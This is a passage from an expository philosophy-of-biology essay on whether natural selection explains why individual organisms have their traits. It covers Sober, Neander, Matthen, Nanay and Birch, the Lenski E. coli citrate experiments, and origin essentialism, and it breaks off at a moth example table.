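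Neander also limited the Positive View to cumulative selection and to traits built from several genetic changes. According to Witteveen, later discussion showed that neither condition is essential, and that the important idea is that an organism could have had different parents. If organism 4 could have been born to organism 2, which had B, then a single round of selection might help explain why organism 4 has G. Otherwise, by Sober's test, selection would not explain it, however many rounds there were.

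## Whether selection creates new traits, and whether that settles the matter

Neander's argument conflated two disputes. The first is whether selection helps create new types of trait or mutation alone creates them. The second is whether selection explains the traits of individuals, which is the question that divides the Positive View from the Negative View. Razeto-Barry and Frick (2011), in *Probabilistic causation and the explanatory role of natural selection*, trace much of the later confusion to Neander's use of a single label for a negative answer to either question.

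They list five things that people have wanted selection to explain: why a trait spreads, why it then persists, how it originated, why a given individual has it, and why that individual exists. They accept that selection can explain all of these except the fourth, which they think it explains only in some special cases. They accept the fifth reluctantly, because anyone's existence depends on so many chance meetings and matings that selection's part in it must be tiny.

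Different kinds of selection explain why traits spread and why they persist. Positive selection replaces an old variant with a fitter new one, while purifying selection soon removes new variants that are less fit than the old one. Purifying selection keeps a species as it is, so it can't build anything new, however long it continues. The idea of purifying selection is older than Darwin, and even natural theologians such as William Paley accepted it. People who picture selection as a sieve may well be thinking of purifying selection, which does work that way.

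### The creative view and its critics

The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan held the non-creative view. On this view, selection can only act on traits that already exist, so mutation must have produced them. In 1932 Morgan described a crowded world where the forms that selection destroyed live alongside the known ones, a picture that Neander later argued against.

Neander's reply, that selection brings together mutations that would otherwise almost never combine, was an old idea. Razeto-Barry and Frick credit the geneticist Hermann Muller with the first clear version, in 1929. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, called selection "a mechanism for generating an exceedingly high degree of improbability". Ernst Mayr, Francisco Ayala, Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould all held some form of the view, and several of its defenders have considered it Darwin's greatest discovery.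 But of eight general evolution textbooks that Razeto-Barry and Frick checked, four had no pages on it and none had more than five.

Beatty's two-part history, *The Creativity of Natural Selection?* (2016 and 2019), describes two claims in this tradition. The first is that selection, not mutation, starts evolutionary change. The second is that selection is partly responsible for the variation it later acts on. Neander's argument uses the second claim, which sounds odd coming from Darwinians because they usually insist that variation arises without regard to what organisms need.

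Gould thought selection could be creative only if variation was plentiful, came in small steps and had no built-in direction. If a single mutation could produce a working eye, or if mutations tended towards whatever the organism needed, selection would do little except remove the failures.

Razeto-Barry and Frick concede the simplest case to Morgan. If a trait needs only one mutation, and everything required for it is already in place, the mutation is no more likely to occur because the trait would be useful. But when a trait needs several, as in Neander's two-gene case, it matters how likely the earlier ones are to spread. Suppose a mutation appears in one member of a population of *N*. Standard results in population genetics give its chance of spreading to the whole population as

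$$\text{neutral: } \frac{1}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{favoured: } \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

where *s* is the proportional advantage in fitness. In a population of 100, a neutral mutation has a 1% chance, while one that brings 5% more offspring has a chance of about 9.5%.

Now take a trait that needs five mutations, each of which arises once, after the one before has either spread or died out. For the fifth to be sure of landing in an organism that has the other four, all four must have spread. The chance of that is 1 in 100 million if they are neutral and about 1 in 12,000 if each is favoured. (Razeto-Barry and Frick raise the formula to the power of five, but the trait exists as soon as the fifth mutation occurs, whether or not it then spreads.)

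The biochemist Michael Behe, a critic of Darwinism, has objected that such calculations assume their result. Anyone who picks a particular trait and stipulates that selection favoured every step towards it will find that selection made it more likely. Razeto-Barry and Frick take the objection seriously, and replace the stipulation with a thought experiment about a world in which no mutation makes any significant difference to reproduction. On the creative view, the types of trait seen on Earth would have been less likely to arise in that world.

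Put this way, the creative view is an empirical claim and could be false. Complicated traits might instead arise through a series of neutral steps, or through the tendency of gene networks to settle into orderly patterns. The arithmetic shows that selection can help create a trait, but we need evidence to tell whether it did so in a given case.

### Replaying the evolution of citrate use

Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all from one ancestral strain. The bacteria live on a small daily ration of glucose. Their flasks also contain a lot of citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't take it in when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations none of the populations could do so, but by generation 31,500 one of them could.

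This may have taken a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations in that population may have made the last step easier. Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples throughout, so Blount, Borland and Lenski could thaw bacteria from different points in the population's past and let them evolve again (*Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, 2008). If one rare mutation was enough, early and late bacteria should have been equally likely to evolve the trait.

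In three experiments, the researchers started 72, 340 and 2,800 cultures, and citrate users arose 4, 5 and 8 times. All seventeen came from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later. The researchers found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain, or among another 9 trillion cells from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Some change by generation 20,000 had made the new ability more likely.

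That is good evidence that the population's history mattered, but the history included drift as well as selection. An earlier mutation that helped make the new trait possible could have spread by chance, whereas Neander's argument requires it to have spread because it was useful.

*Fine-Tuning Citrate Synthase Flux Potentiates and Refines Metabolic Innovation in the Lenski Evolution Experiment* (Quandt et al., 2015) reports a mutation that fits Neander's account well. It arose before the bacteria could use citrate, but selection could already favour it because it helped them grow on acetate, a waste product of their own metabolism. It later helped to keep the first citrate users, which used it poorly, from dying out.

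Leon and colleagues (2018) complicate this in *Innovation in an E. coli Evolution Experiment Is Contingent on Maintaining Adaptive Potential Until Competition Subsides*. They put the first citrate mutation into bacteria from many points in the population's history. The mutation was already slightly beneficial in the original ancestor, but other available mutations offered larger benefits and would have outcompeted it. Later the population acquired mutations that made the citrate mutation harmful. It became useful again only after further changes, and by then it also faced less competition from other beneficial mutations. Selection therefore seems to have kept the bacteria from evolving to use citrate for thousands of generations.

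The delay also depended on the conditions. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food and obtained 46 independent citrate users. The first steps took as few as 12 generations. The title of their paper, *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, names the two transport genes involved.

These results support a modest form of the creative view. Past selection changes which new traits are likely to arise, and sometimes makes a useful one less likely. In a lottery machine that keeps every correct number, keeping a number doesn't change which numbers are likely to be drawn next.

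### From jaws to genes

Martínez and Moya try to identify the kind of causation at work when selection shapes later variation. They borrow the idea of downward causation from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who held that events at a higher level of organisation, such as the level of whole organisms, partly determine what exists at a lower one, such as the level of molecules.

Campbell's example is the jaw of a worker ant or termite. Its muscles attach at places that make it an efficient lever. Within one insect, the causes run upwards, from DNA to proteins to the jaw. But to understand why the insect has that DNA, we also have to know about levers, because ancestors whose jaws were better levers left more offspring. What happened to whole insects therefore affected which DNA later insects inherited.

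Martínez and Moya say that they are not adding a second kind of causal force. Within a single generation, causation runs only upward, from genes to bodies. The downward influence appears over several generations, as the success or failure of bodies determines which genes are passed on.

All this strengthens the case for the creative view, but Martínez and Moya go further. They conclude that selection can also influence individuals, since it influences the genes of later generations and those genes build later individuals. This is true in the sense that selection affects what future individuals will be like. But Sober and Neander disagreed about whether selection explains why a particular individual has its trait, and Cheng complains that Martínez and Moya, like Neander, have confused the two questions. Martínez and Moya also list Denis Walsh among the writers who treat selection as a mere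 filter, although Razeto-Barry and Frick place his 1998 paper among the defences of the creative view.

### Walsh's distinction

Walsh's paper, "The Scope of Selection", argued that a sentence like "selection explains why an individual in this population has trait F" can mean two things:

1. Selection explains why there is something in the population that has F.
2. There is something in the population of which selection explains why *it* has F.

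Cheng sets these out in logical notation, with *E* for the explanation and *P* for the population:

$$1.\quad E \text{ explains why } \exists x\,(x \in P \wedge Fx)$$

$$2.\quad \exists x\,(x \in P \wedge E \text{ explains why } Fx)$$

The symbol ∃*x* means "there is some *x* such that". It falls inside what *E* explains in the first formula and outside it in the second.

A raffle illustrates the difference. If the organisers keep drawing until they reach a ticket that somebody bought, that rule explains why there is a winner. It doesn't follow that the rule explains why any particular person won, since a win by anyone else with a ticket would have satisfied it equally well.

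The same reasoning applies to the population of ten dark and ninety pale organisms. If the surroundings had been so hostile to dark organisms that they all died young, the next generation would have had no dark members. So the first claim is true: the fact that selection favoured dark organisms, instead of eliminating them, helps explain why the next generation has any.

The second claim is true only if selection explains why some particular dark organism is dark rather than pale. The hostile surroundings would have prevented the twenty dark offspring from being born, but would not have made any of them pale, so by Sober's test the second claim is false of all twenty.

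Walsh thinks that making selection cumulative changes nothing here. When someone asks why organism A has a trait, the question already takes A's existence for granted, and on Walsh's account it takes the existence of A's ancestors for granted too. Once they are all in place, the rest is inheritance and mutation. Razeto-Barry and Frick put much the same thought in terms of probability:

$$P(a \text{ has } F \mid a \text{ exists, selection}) = P(a \text{ has } F \mid a \text{ exists, no selection})$$

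They allow exceptions where selection alters the surroundings in which an organism develops, but otherwise they think the two sides are equal.

The raffle shows, without relying on any theory of explanation or identity, that the first claim does not entail the second. To show that the second claim is *false* of the dark organisms, one has to assume that none of them could have had a pale parent, and that explaining why an organism is dark rather than pale requires a difference that would have made that same organism pale. Walsh makes a similar assumption when he holds the ancestors fixed. If A could have had other parents, taking A's existence for granted would not settle who those parents were. The distinction therefore defeats Neander's argument for the Positive View but does not establish the Negative View.

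### Where the two disputes come apart

In *On the Explanatory Roles of Natural Selection* (2005), the philosopher Patrick Forber also distinguished between selection's role in explaining the origin of complex adaptations and its role in explaining why individuals have the traits they do. He held that selection plays the first role for traits that need several mutations. But as Helgeson notes, Forber recognised that the Negative View is consistent with this. Someone can accept that selection helps explain the origin of the thumb and deny that it explains why you have one rather than lack one.

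Walsh's 1998 paper combines the two in this way. Razeto-Barry and Frick think Sober had never considered how traits originate. According to Cheng, Sober confirmed in 2020 that the Negative View is not about whether selection is creative.

It also seems that the Positive View could be true even if the creative view were false. Neander held that if selection does not help create traits, it can't explain why individuals have them. But suppose an organism could have had different parents, and that dark and pale organisms have both existed for as long as the population has. Selection might then have improved a given organism's chances of having a dark parent, and so of being dark, without having created anything. If so, neither refuting nor establishing the creative view would settle whether the Positive View is true.

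Forber did not think this settled the dispute about individuals. Forber holds that the Negative View relies on the metaphysical doctrine that an organism could not have had different parents, that the view is only as reasonable as this doctrine, and that biologists do not need the doctrine. Helgeson replies that anyone who claims selection explains why this organism has a trait rather than lacking it must also say what would count as the same organism without the trait.

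### What is left of Neander's case

The first three steps of Neander's argument, which lead to the creative view, all stand. Walsh's distinction does not challenge them, and the citrate experiments provide at least one real case of what these steps describe.

The difficulty lies in the last two steps, which go from the origin of the type to the individual that inherits it. Cheng thinks an explanation can, in principle, take these steps. When we ask why A has a thumb rather than lacking one, we assume that A exists but not that thumbs do. If thumbs had never existed, A might have existed without one, so explaining why there are thumbs might help explain why A has one.

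Cheng's route fails in Neander's own examples because mutation, not selection, makes the difference in them. Suppose an organism gained a new trait when mutation B2 joined A2, and passed the trait to a descendant. Had the mutation not occurred, that descendant might still have been born to the same line of parents, but without the trait. So the mutation explains why the descendant has the trait rather than lacking it, and selection had not made that mutation any more likely to occur in the descendant's ancestor. To use Cheng's route, Neander would need a case in which selection changed what happened in the individual's own line without affecting whether the individual existed.

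A better answer for Neander is to drop the "rather than" from the question. Helgeson suggests that many defenders of the Positive View really want to know why an individual has an adaptation, with no alternative specified, and points out that Neander's 1988 paper doesn't mention an alternative. On that reading, the trait's history is part of the answer. You have a thumb because you inherited the genes for it, and those genes existed partly because selection had favoured earlier stages of the thumb.

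This answer also avoids Birch's absurd conclusion that selection for the appendix helps explain your thumb. Neander can require that, to explain your thumb, selection must have helped create the thumb as a type of trait. Selection for slightly more mobile thumbs did this by spreading genes on which later improvements depended, whereas selection for the appendix only kept some of the same ancestors alive. The creative view thus separates the part of your ancestors' history that bears on your thumb from the part that bears only on your existence.

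This would mean that Neander no longer contradicts Sober, who denied only that selection explains why you have a thumb rather than lacking one. Yet Neander seems to have wanted to contradict Sober, since the 1995 rejoinder describes the disputed claim as one about why we have a trait "as opposed to some other trait". To defend the Positive View in that sense, Neander would have to show that the very same organism could have existed with the other trait if selection had gone differently, and the creativity of selection does not show that.

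## Whether the same organism could have had different parents

Sober's argument about organism 4 assumes that it would have had the same parent even if selection had been different. If it would instead have been born to organism 2, which had trait B, selection would have changed its trait by changing its parent.

Pust (2001), in *Natural Selection Explanation and Origin Essentialism*, supported this assumption with origin essentialism, the doctrine that an organism could not have come from parents other than its actual ones. Pust thinks that Sober and Walsh relied on this doctrine without stating it, and that their case against the Positive View is no more plausible than the doctrine.

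### Kripke and the Queen

The best-known defence of the doctrine is in Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, which takes Queen Elizabeth II as its example. We can easily imagine that she never became queen, or that she ended up a pauper, by keeping the actual history of the world up to some point in her life and letting events go differently from then on. It is harder to imagine her having different parents. A girl who came from a different egg and sperm would seem to be another girl, however closely she resembled the Queen. Kripke concludes that "anything coming from a different origin would not be this object" (quoted in Kahn 2025, *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy*).

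Many philosophers find it obvious that the same organism could not have had different parents. Kahn collects examples, mostly from ethics. In one, Derek Parfit discusses a woman who wondered who we would have been if our parents had married other people, and answers "No one". Pust adds that the doctrine is harder to resist for organisms than for persons. Someone who believes in souls might suppose that the same soul could have entered a different body, but evolutionary biology is only about the bodies.

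The arguments for the doctrine are weaker than its popularity suggests. Robertson (1998), in *Possibilities and the Arguments for Origin Essentialism*, found two of the best-known defences, by Nathan Salmon and Graeme Forbes, inadequate. Kahn rejects two further lines of support.

One argument that an organism could not have had different parents is that other parents would have had a child with different genes, and different genes make a different individual. Kahn asks us to imagine two worlds that are exactly alike until a doctor joins an egg and a sperm in a dish. In one of them, a single letter of DNA then mutates in a stretch that has no function. It's implausible that this mutation produces a different embryo, so the same embryo could have had slightly different genes.

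The other appeals to gametes, the egg and sperm. On this view, an embryo could not have come from a different egg or sperm, and nobody else could have produced that egg or sperm. But surgeons have transplanted ovaries and testicles from one person to another, and pregnancies have followed, so different people can supply the same gametes. Kahn also asks why only the gametes should matter. When a doctor injects a sperm into an egg, the syringe is part of the embryo's origin too, but nobody thinks that a different syringe would have made a different child.

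These objections may well show that origin essentialism does not hold in every possible case, but they give little support to the Positive View. An egg from a transplanted ovary carries the same genes it would have carried in the donor, so the child inherits the same traits from it. The mutation in the dish changes the embryo's genes, but its parents stay the same and selection plays no part in the change. Contradicting Sober requires a case in which the same organism has a different parent and *therefore* inherits a different trait.

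### Two possible mates

Matthen (1999) offers such a case in *Evolution, Wisconsin style*. Neander had made the Positive View depend on selection being cumulative, but Matthen dropped that requirement and argued from sexual reproduction instead.

A gene has two versions, b and B, and every organism carries two copies, one from each parent. Selection favours bb organisms, so one bb organism mates with another. Their offspring, X, is bb because neither parent has a B to pass on. If selection had favoured BB organisms, the first organism would have mated with a BB organism instead, and their offspring, Y, would have been Bb.

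| | Selection favours bb | Selection favours BB |
|---|---|---|
| The parent | bb | bb |
| Its mate | bb | BB |
| Their offspring | X, which is bb | Y, which is Bb |

If X and Y are the same individual, selection explains why that individual is bb rather than Bb. In Sober's family tree, the alternative offspring share no parent, and most people automatically take them to be different organisms. Here X and Y share one parent, and Helgeson observes that this makes the judgement a little less automatic.

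Selection can influence the choice of mate without determining it. Suppose the parent chooses a mate at random from five bb and five BB candidates. If four of the BB candidates die first, the chance of a bb mate rises from 50% to about 83%. If four of the bb candidates die instead, it falls to about 17%. Both sides can agree that selection greatly affects how likely *this parent's offspring* is to be bb, but they disagree about whether that phrase refers to the same individual in both histories.

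Natural selection might not explain why an individual has its traits. An election can explain why a country has a socialist prime minister rather than a conservative one, but not why the woman who won is a socialist. "The prime minister" refers to whoever holds the office, and a different result would have put a different person in it. Likewise, two possible offspring, X and Y, would occupy the same place in their parent's life, but it doesn't follow that they are the same organism.

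Matthen thought Sober's assumption that the same organism must have the same parents was gratuitous because it is "extraneous to population genetics." The objection is appealing because the formula for the share of dark organisms in the next generation requires only the present shares and the two fitnesses. A biologist can use it to calculate how many dark offspring there would have been under other conditions without asking which of the actual offspring would have been among them.

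But this argument counts equally against Matthen, because if population genetics doesn't identify individuals across alternative histories, it no more supports calling X and Y the same than calling them different.

Even the uncontroversial claim about populations assumes, as Pust points out in a note, that the same population could have had different members. If a population were simply a set of particular organisms, different selection would have produced a different population. Selection then couldn't explain why *this* population has so many dark members, because this population couldn't have had any others. Biologists do make this assumption, but not because of anything in the formula.

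### What would make X and Y the same

Matthen suggested another way of thinking about organisms, as what Lewens (2001), in *Sex and selection*, calls "receptacles for collections of genes". On this view, the same organism that received two copies of b could have received a b and a B instead.

Lewens asks what the receptacle is supposed to be. If it is something abstract, such as the bare possibility of an organism, then it makes no difference whether reproduction is sexual, because Sober's organism 4 would also be a receptacle, and organism 2 could have filled it with B. Lewens counts this against the abstract reading, since Matthen limited his claim that selection explains individual traits to sexual reproduction.

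The receptacle might instead be something concrete, but the only candidates Lewens can find are the gametes. An egg exists before fertilisation, and selection may explain why a sperm carrying b reached it rather than one carrying B. Lewens accepts this but denies that it explains why an *organism* has its traits.

In a note in *Origins Are Not Essences in Evolutionary Systematics*, Matthen (2002) credits Lewens with showing that the argument need not be confined to sexual reproduction. Lewens had meant this as an objection, but Matthen accepted it as a generalisation. As a result, Matthen's case loses its main attraction, since the rival offspring in the asexual version no longer share a parent.

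"Is Sex Really Necessary?" (2003) replied directly to Lewens. Witteveen cites it, along with the 1999 paper, for the view that a scientific account of selection should not rely on everyday intuitions about identity. That view is a reason to distrust the parentage rule, but it does not supply a replacement. The abstract receptacle seems too much like the office of prime minister, which different individuals may fill.

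Pust considers a more definite rule, which some of Matthen's remarks suggest: an organism in an alternative history is X if it is the offspring of one of X's parents. That would make Y the same individual as X. But X has two parents, and each of them could have mated with someone else. Suppose the first had produced Y with a BB mate while the second produced Z with another. By the rule,

$$Y = X \quad\text{and}\quad Z = X, \quad\text{so}\quad Y = Z$$

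Yet Y and Z would be two animals, which could stand side by side in the same field. The rule therefore can't be right. (Two offspring of the same parent would cause the same trouble.)

A defender of the Positive View could repair the rule by identifying X as whatever organism grows from a certain egg, whichever sperm fertilises it. An egg normally grows into only one organism, so Pust's duplicates would not arise, and selection among possible fathers would help explain why X is bb rather than Bb. This may be the best available treatment of Matthen's case. But someone else could use the same reasoning to identify X by the sperm and reach different verdicts about which organism is X, and it is hard to see what would settle whether to use the egg or the sperm.

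The egg rule is also less useful for selection for thumbs than for a single round of mating. That selection took many generations, and if it had gone differently, the mother who made the egg would have had different ancestors. We would then need a further rule for deciding whether an egg she made in one history is the same egg as one she made in the other.

Pust replied to Matthen again in 2004. According to Helgeson, both that reply and Lewens's paper try to turn Matthen's suggestion into a workable theory of identity and then criticise the result. Birch quotes Pust as saying that the theory would have to imply that a suitable change in selection "would have resulted in the same individual's having a different trait". This is the same requirement as in Sober's original argument.

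### Where continuity runs out

After Matthen and Pust, most writers assumed that only the Negative View depended on a theory of identity, and many counted this against it. Helgeson argued in 2015 that the Positive View depends on one too, since its defenders have to say what would make an organism in the other history the same individual as X.

An obvious response is that people say this sort of thing all the time. A runner who says "If I'd trained harder, I might have finished" doesn't have to prove that the imagined finisher is the same person. Helgeson agrees, but thinks we still follow a rule, which we seldom notice, that the imagined person must be the same as the actual one. To show this, Helgeson offers a deliberately silly explanation for getting to work at 9:00 rather than 9:30, which is having woken up that morning instead of dying in the night. This would require a history in which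 Helgeson dies in the night and still arrives at 9:30. Helgeson imagines producing security footage from that history and pointing to a colleague, Charlotte, who comes through the door at 9:30. Anyone sensible would reply that the person in the footage is Charlotte, not Helgeson.

We mostly identify people in imagined situations by their physical and psychological continuity over time. The runner who failed and the imagined runner who finished are the same person because they share a past up to the day when the training could have gone differently. By the same rule, Kripke can imagine the Queen as a pauper.

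Tracing X and Y back in time doesn't connect them. Their histories separate when selection acts on the parents' generation, before either organism exists. X can be traced back only to its conception in one history, and Y only to a different conception in the other, so neither can be traced to the point where the histories were still one. The connection already fails in Sober's and Matthen's examples, which cover only two generations, and a real adaptation would probably need hundreds or thousands.

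The population, however, already existed when the histories separated. The mostly dark population and the mostly pale one both trace back to a single population. This may be why hardly anyone objects to saying that selection explains why this very population is mostly dark.

Broken continuity only removes our usual reason for calling X and Y the same individual. It doesn't prove that they are different, so the everyday rule does not establish origin essentialism either. Both sides need more than that rule. Sober needs a necessary condition for being X, such as having X's parents, while his critics need a sufficient condition, one that would guarantee that an organism in the other history *is* X. Birch grants Sober the parentage rule for the sake of argument, but Helgeson notes that this does not supply the condition that the Positive View needs.

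Helgeson concludes that defenders of the Positive View must either work out and defend a sufficient condition, which Helgeson calls "a tall order", or reconsider whether they are contradicting Sober at all. The second option would mean settling for the question without a "rather than", which Neander could already have done.

Helgeson seems right about this, at least for anyone who claims to have found an actual case of selection explaining an individual's trait. But a critic who only wants to show that Sober's argument is incomplete need only point out that it assumes something about parentage and ask for a reason to believe it.

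### From "could have" to "would have"

Witteveen thinks that even a good theory of identity would not be enough for the Positive View. Suppose someone showed that organism 4 *could* have been the offspring of organism 2. That wouldn't show that organism 4 *would* have been its offspring if selection had favoured B. Organism 2 might have had other offspring instead, and organism 4 might never have existed. Sober's critics would therefore also have to show that a change in selection can cause an individual to have a different parent, one with the other trait.

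Merely rejecting origin essentialism falls far short of meeting Witteveen's demand, and Pust likewise says that the doctrine's falsity would not establish the Positive View. Suppose that souls exist and that the one in organism 4 could have entered any body. A change in which trait helps organisms survive would still give us no reason to expect that soul in an offspring of organism 2 rather than somewhere else, or nowhere. The egg rule does better, because the egg already exists and selection among males affects which sperm reaches it, so the demand can be met.

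The difference between "could" and "would" also helps Sober. Origin essentialism rules out different parents in every possible circumstance, so Kahn can attack it with unlikely ones. Sober's argument needs only the premise that organism 4 would not *in fact* have had a different parent if selection had favoured B. This claim is far weaker, and the possibility of transplanted ovaries does not refute it. Pust was right that the argument lacked a premise about parentage, but it does not need one as strong as Pust supplied.

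The Negative View is that selection cannot explain the traits of individuals. A premise weaker than origin essentialism would support only a weaker conclusion, because there might be some unusual organism whose parentage depended on selection in a way that helps explain its traits. Defenders of the view would have to check each proposed case.

They may prefer that to relying on the full doctrine. Lewens, who rejected Matthen's argument, later called origin essentialism a "fragile foundation" in *The fragility of origin essentialism*, which concerns the ethics of fertility treatments that replace a mother's mitochondria. Lewens finds the version based on gametes even more questionable. Witteveen, however, doubts that Sober's critics can simply borrow objections from metaphysics, because many of them concern tables and chairs, which do not reproduce.

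Critics have shown that Sober's 1995 argument depends on an assumption about parentage that he never defended. But they have not described a case in which you would have existed as an animal without thumbs. Until someone does, Sober's side has the stronger position on this question, though more because its opponents lack a theory of identity than because it has proved its own.

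## What counts as explaining one trait rather than another

Someone who grants that organisms could not have had different parents can still attack the first step of Sober's argument, the rule about what counts as an explanation. Birch does this, and states the simple counterfactual criterion for any cause C with an alternative C\*, and any outcome E with an alternative E\*:

$$C \text{ rather than } C^{*} \text{ helps explain } E \text{ rather than } E^{*} \;\text{ only if }\; (C^{*} \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; E^{*})$$

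The boxed arrow means that if C\* had happened, E\* would have happened. The rule is an "only if" condition, so it can rule out an explanation but can't establish one. In Sober's argument, C is selection for one trait and C\* is selection for the other.

Walsh, Pust and the philosopher Ulrich Stegmann also rely on this rule. Stegmann (2010) agrees that selection helps explain why an organism's mother lived long enough to reproduce. But if she had died young, the organism would not have had the other trait, because it would not have existed. Stegmann concludes that selection is irrelevant to why the organism has one trait rather than the other.

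Helgeson leaves open whether a different cause must bring about the alternative outcome or need only make it more likely. Organism 4 fails even the looser test because, leaving mutation aside, its chance of having B would have been zero under either kind of selection.

The rule also fits the philosopher James Woodward's general theory of explanation. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he holds that an explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. According to Cheng, Woodward stressed the "rather than" in Sober's question and endorsed the Negative View on that basis.

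### The death of an uncle

Nanay agrees with Sober that selection can't explain why an organism has a trait if selection has no causal influence on whether the organism has it. But Nanay thinks selection does have such an influence, because food and space are limited.

In the simplest case, an organism O inherited trait A from its mother. Her brother had a different trait, B, and they had only enough food for one. The brother died, so the mother lived and produced O. If he had survived, she would have starved and O could not have inherited A from her. His death therefore seems relevant to O's having A, and selection for A explains his death.

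The same thing can happen in a larger population. Suppose the surroundings can support only 100 organisms, all of which have B until a mutation produces A. Each time an organism with B dies, it leaves more for the others, and so improves the chances of those with A. Nanay's argument then has three links:

1. O's chance of having A depends on whether its mother survived and had A.
2. Her chance of surviving depends on whether organisms with B died.
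3. Their chance of dying depends on selection for A.

So O's chance of having A depends on selection for A.

Nanay acknowledges that chains like this can fail. A hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling down the hill, and survives because of ducking, but it doesn't follow that the hiker would have died if there had been no boulder. This is because only the second link, from ducking to survival, assumes that the boulder is there. Nanay argues that the links about O all assume the same things, namely the laws of biology and the limits on resources.

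Another worry is that the chain would let selection for A explain traits unrelated to A. Suppose O's mother also had an unrelated trait C and passed it on. The deaths of organisms with B helped her survive, so selection for A would seem to explain why O has C. Nanay replies that those deaths do not help organisms with C in general, unless C and A tend to occur together. This is true, but O's traits depend on whether *its own mother* survived, and the deaths helped her whatever other traits she had. The chain therefore seems to have the same fault as the simple argument, which implied that selection for the appendix explains your thumb.

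Stegmann's main objection was that Nanay had left out the "rather than". Nanay put it back in a short reply, also in 2010. In that version, O's having A rather than B depends on its mother's surviving and having A, which depends on selection against B. Stegmann and Helgeson both rejected the first half of this, as Witteveen recounts. The possibilities are:

| | Mother survives | Mother dies young |
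|---|---|---|
| Mother has A | O has A | O never exists |
| Mother has B | O has B | O never exists |

If O's mother had been born with B and survived, O would have had B. But selection in her generation affects whether she survives, not which trait she was born with. So it can make the difference between O having A and O never existing, but not between O having A and O having B.

Helgeson's objection to chains of explanation applies here too. Suppose you pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five workers to one, who dies, and there is a funeral. Pulling the lever explains why one worker died rather than five, and that worker's death explains why there was a funeral rather than none. But pulling the lever doesn't explain why there was a funeral rather than none, because otherwise there would have been five funerals. The chain fails because the alternative to the one death is five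 deaths in the first link and no deaths in the second.

The alternative in Nanay's chain also changes midway, from the mother dying to her having B. Nanay checked that the links share background assumptions, but they must also share an alternative. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, concludes that Nanay's argument doesn't address Sober's claim.

Stegmann thought that selection explains more than facts about populations. The usual list of what it explains already includes the survival of particular organisms. Stegmann added "trait facts", facts about individuals that involve their traits, and argued that biologists who study small-scale evolution rely on selection to explain them. He distinguished these from the fact that an individual has one trait rather than another, so one can accept that selection explains trait facts and still hold the Negative View.

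### The strike and the leaves

Nanay tried to show that selection makes the required difference. Birch concedes that it doesn't, but argues that the simple counterfactual criterion is the wrong test for explanation.

Suppose a traveller wants to go from London to Paris by train, but there are leaves on the line in London and the drivers in Paris are on strike. Both the leaves and the strike obviously help explain why the traveller is in London rather than Paris. Yet the criterion implies that neither does, because removing just one of them would still have left the traveller in London.

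Birch thinks this happens all the time in biology. Suppose a moth, M, is dark because its parents had the gene for dark colour, and selection against pale moths was so strong that parents with the pale gene would have died before reproducing. Then it is false that M would have been pale if its parents had had the pale gene, because M would not have existed. The criterion therefore implies that the parents' genes are irrelevant to M's colour, which is absurd. This is especially awkward for Sober's side, which says that inheritance, not selection, explains M's colour. If the criterion is wrong about inheritance, it may also be wrong about selection.

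That would undermine Sober's argument without showing that selection explains anything. For this Birch needs a better rule, and takes one from *Depth* (2008), a book by the philosopher Michael Strevens. To explain why E happened rather than E\*, Strevens's recipe has four conditions:

1. Construct a true explanation of why E happened, without mentioning E\*.
2. Construct an account of how E\* could have happened, which is true except that it removes certain actual facts, the "switching events".
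3. Make sure that each switching event also appears in the explanation of E.
4. Use the most plausible account of how E\* could have happened.

The switching events then explain why E happened rather than E\*. In Strevens's example, as Witteveen retells it, the question is why Grigori Rasputin's killers drowned him rather than throwing him into a volcano. The true explanation includes a river and no volcano, while the most plausible alternative has a volcano and no river. The killers therefore drowned him rather than throwing him into a volcano because there was a river nearby and no volcano.

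To apply the simple criterion, we change the cause and check whether the alternative outcome would follow. The recipe reverses this order, so we start with the alternative outcome and work out what would have had to change. The recipe gives the right answer about the train, because the traveller could have reached Paris only if the drivers had been working *and* the line had been clear.

Birch applies the recipe to a population of asexual organisms with two genes, each with two versions. The possible combinations are AB, Ab, aB and ab. The population starts with an AB organism, O1. AB is the fittest combination, so selection removes mutants as they arise, and three generations later every organism, including O6, is still AB. Why does O6 have AB rather than ab?

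For O6 to have ab, two mutations would have had to occur in its line of ancestors. Selection would also have had to be different, because under the actual selection the mutants would have left no descendants. The most plausible account of O6's having ab therefore changes both the mutations and the selection, so by the recipe both help explain why O6 has AB.

If this is right, it applies widely. Birch expects selection to count as explaining why an organism has one trait rather than another whenever the organism could have had the other trait only through intermediate forms that selection would have removed. For example, selection would explain why an insect looks like a stick rather than a leaf, and why a bat has fur rather than feathers.

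It would also deal with Birch's worry that the Negative View seems to leave a chameleon's fit to its surroundings unexplained. Walsh had suggested that organisms fit their surroundings partly because they adjust to them as they develop. Birch replies that a human baby is just as adjustable, but would not become good at catching flies if left in the chameleon's tree. On the recipe, selection can explain the fit. Life in trees selects against mutations that would make a chameleon worse at living there, so the most plausible way for this chameleon to have suited a different environment would involve different selection.

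### What the question takes for granted

McLoone objected in 2013 that Birch had simply changed the meaning of "explanation". Witteveen considers this objection too hasty because, if Birch's account of explanation is better, Sober's defenders ought to accept it.

Witteveen's own reply, like Walsh's reply to Neander, starts from what we assume when we ask the question. If you ask why Thom has blue eyes rather than brown, you assume that Thom exists and has eyes of one colour or the other. Someone who answers "If Thom had never been born..." has misunderstood you. The question is "*Given that Thom exists*, why are his eyes blue rather than brown?" According to Witteveen, both Nanay and Birch overlook this and explain why an organism exists as if that explained its traits.

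The moth is a good test, and it helps to set out every combination:

| | Strong selection against pale | No selection on colour | Strong selection against dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents have the dark gene | M is dark | M is dark | M never exists |
| Parents have the pale gene | M never exists | M is pale | M is pale |

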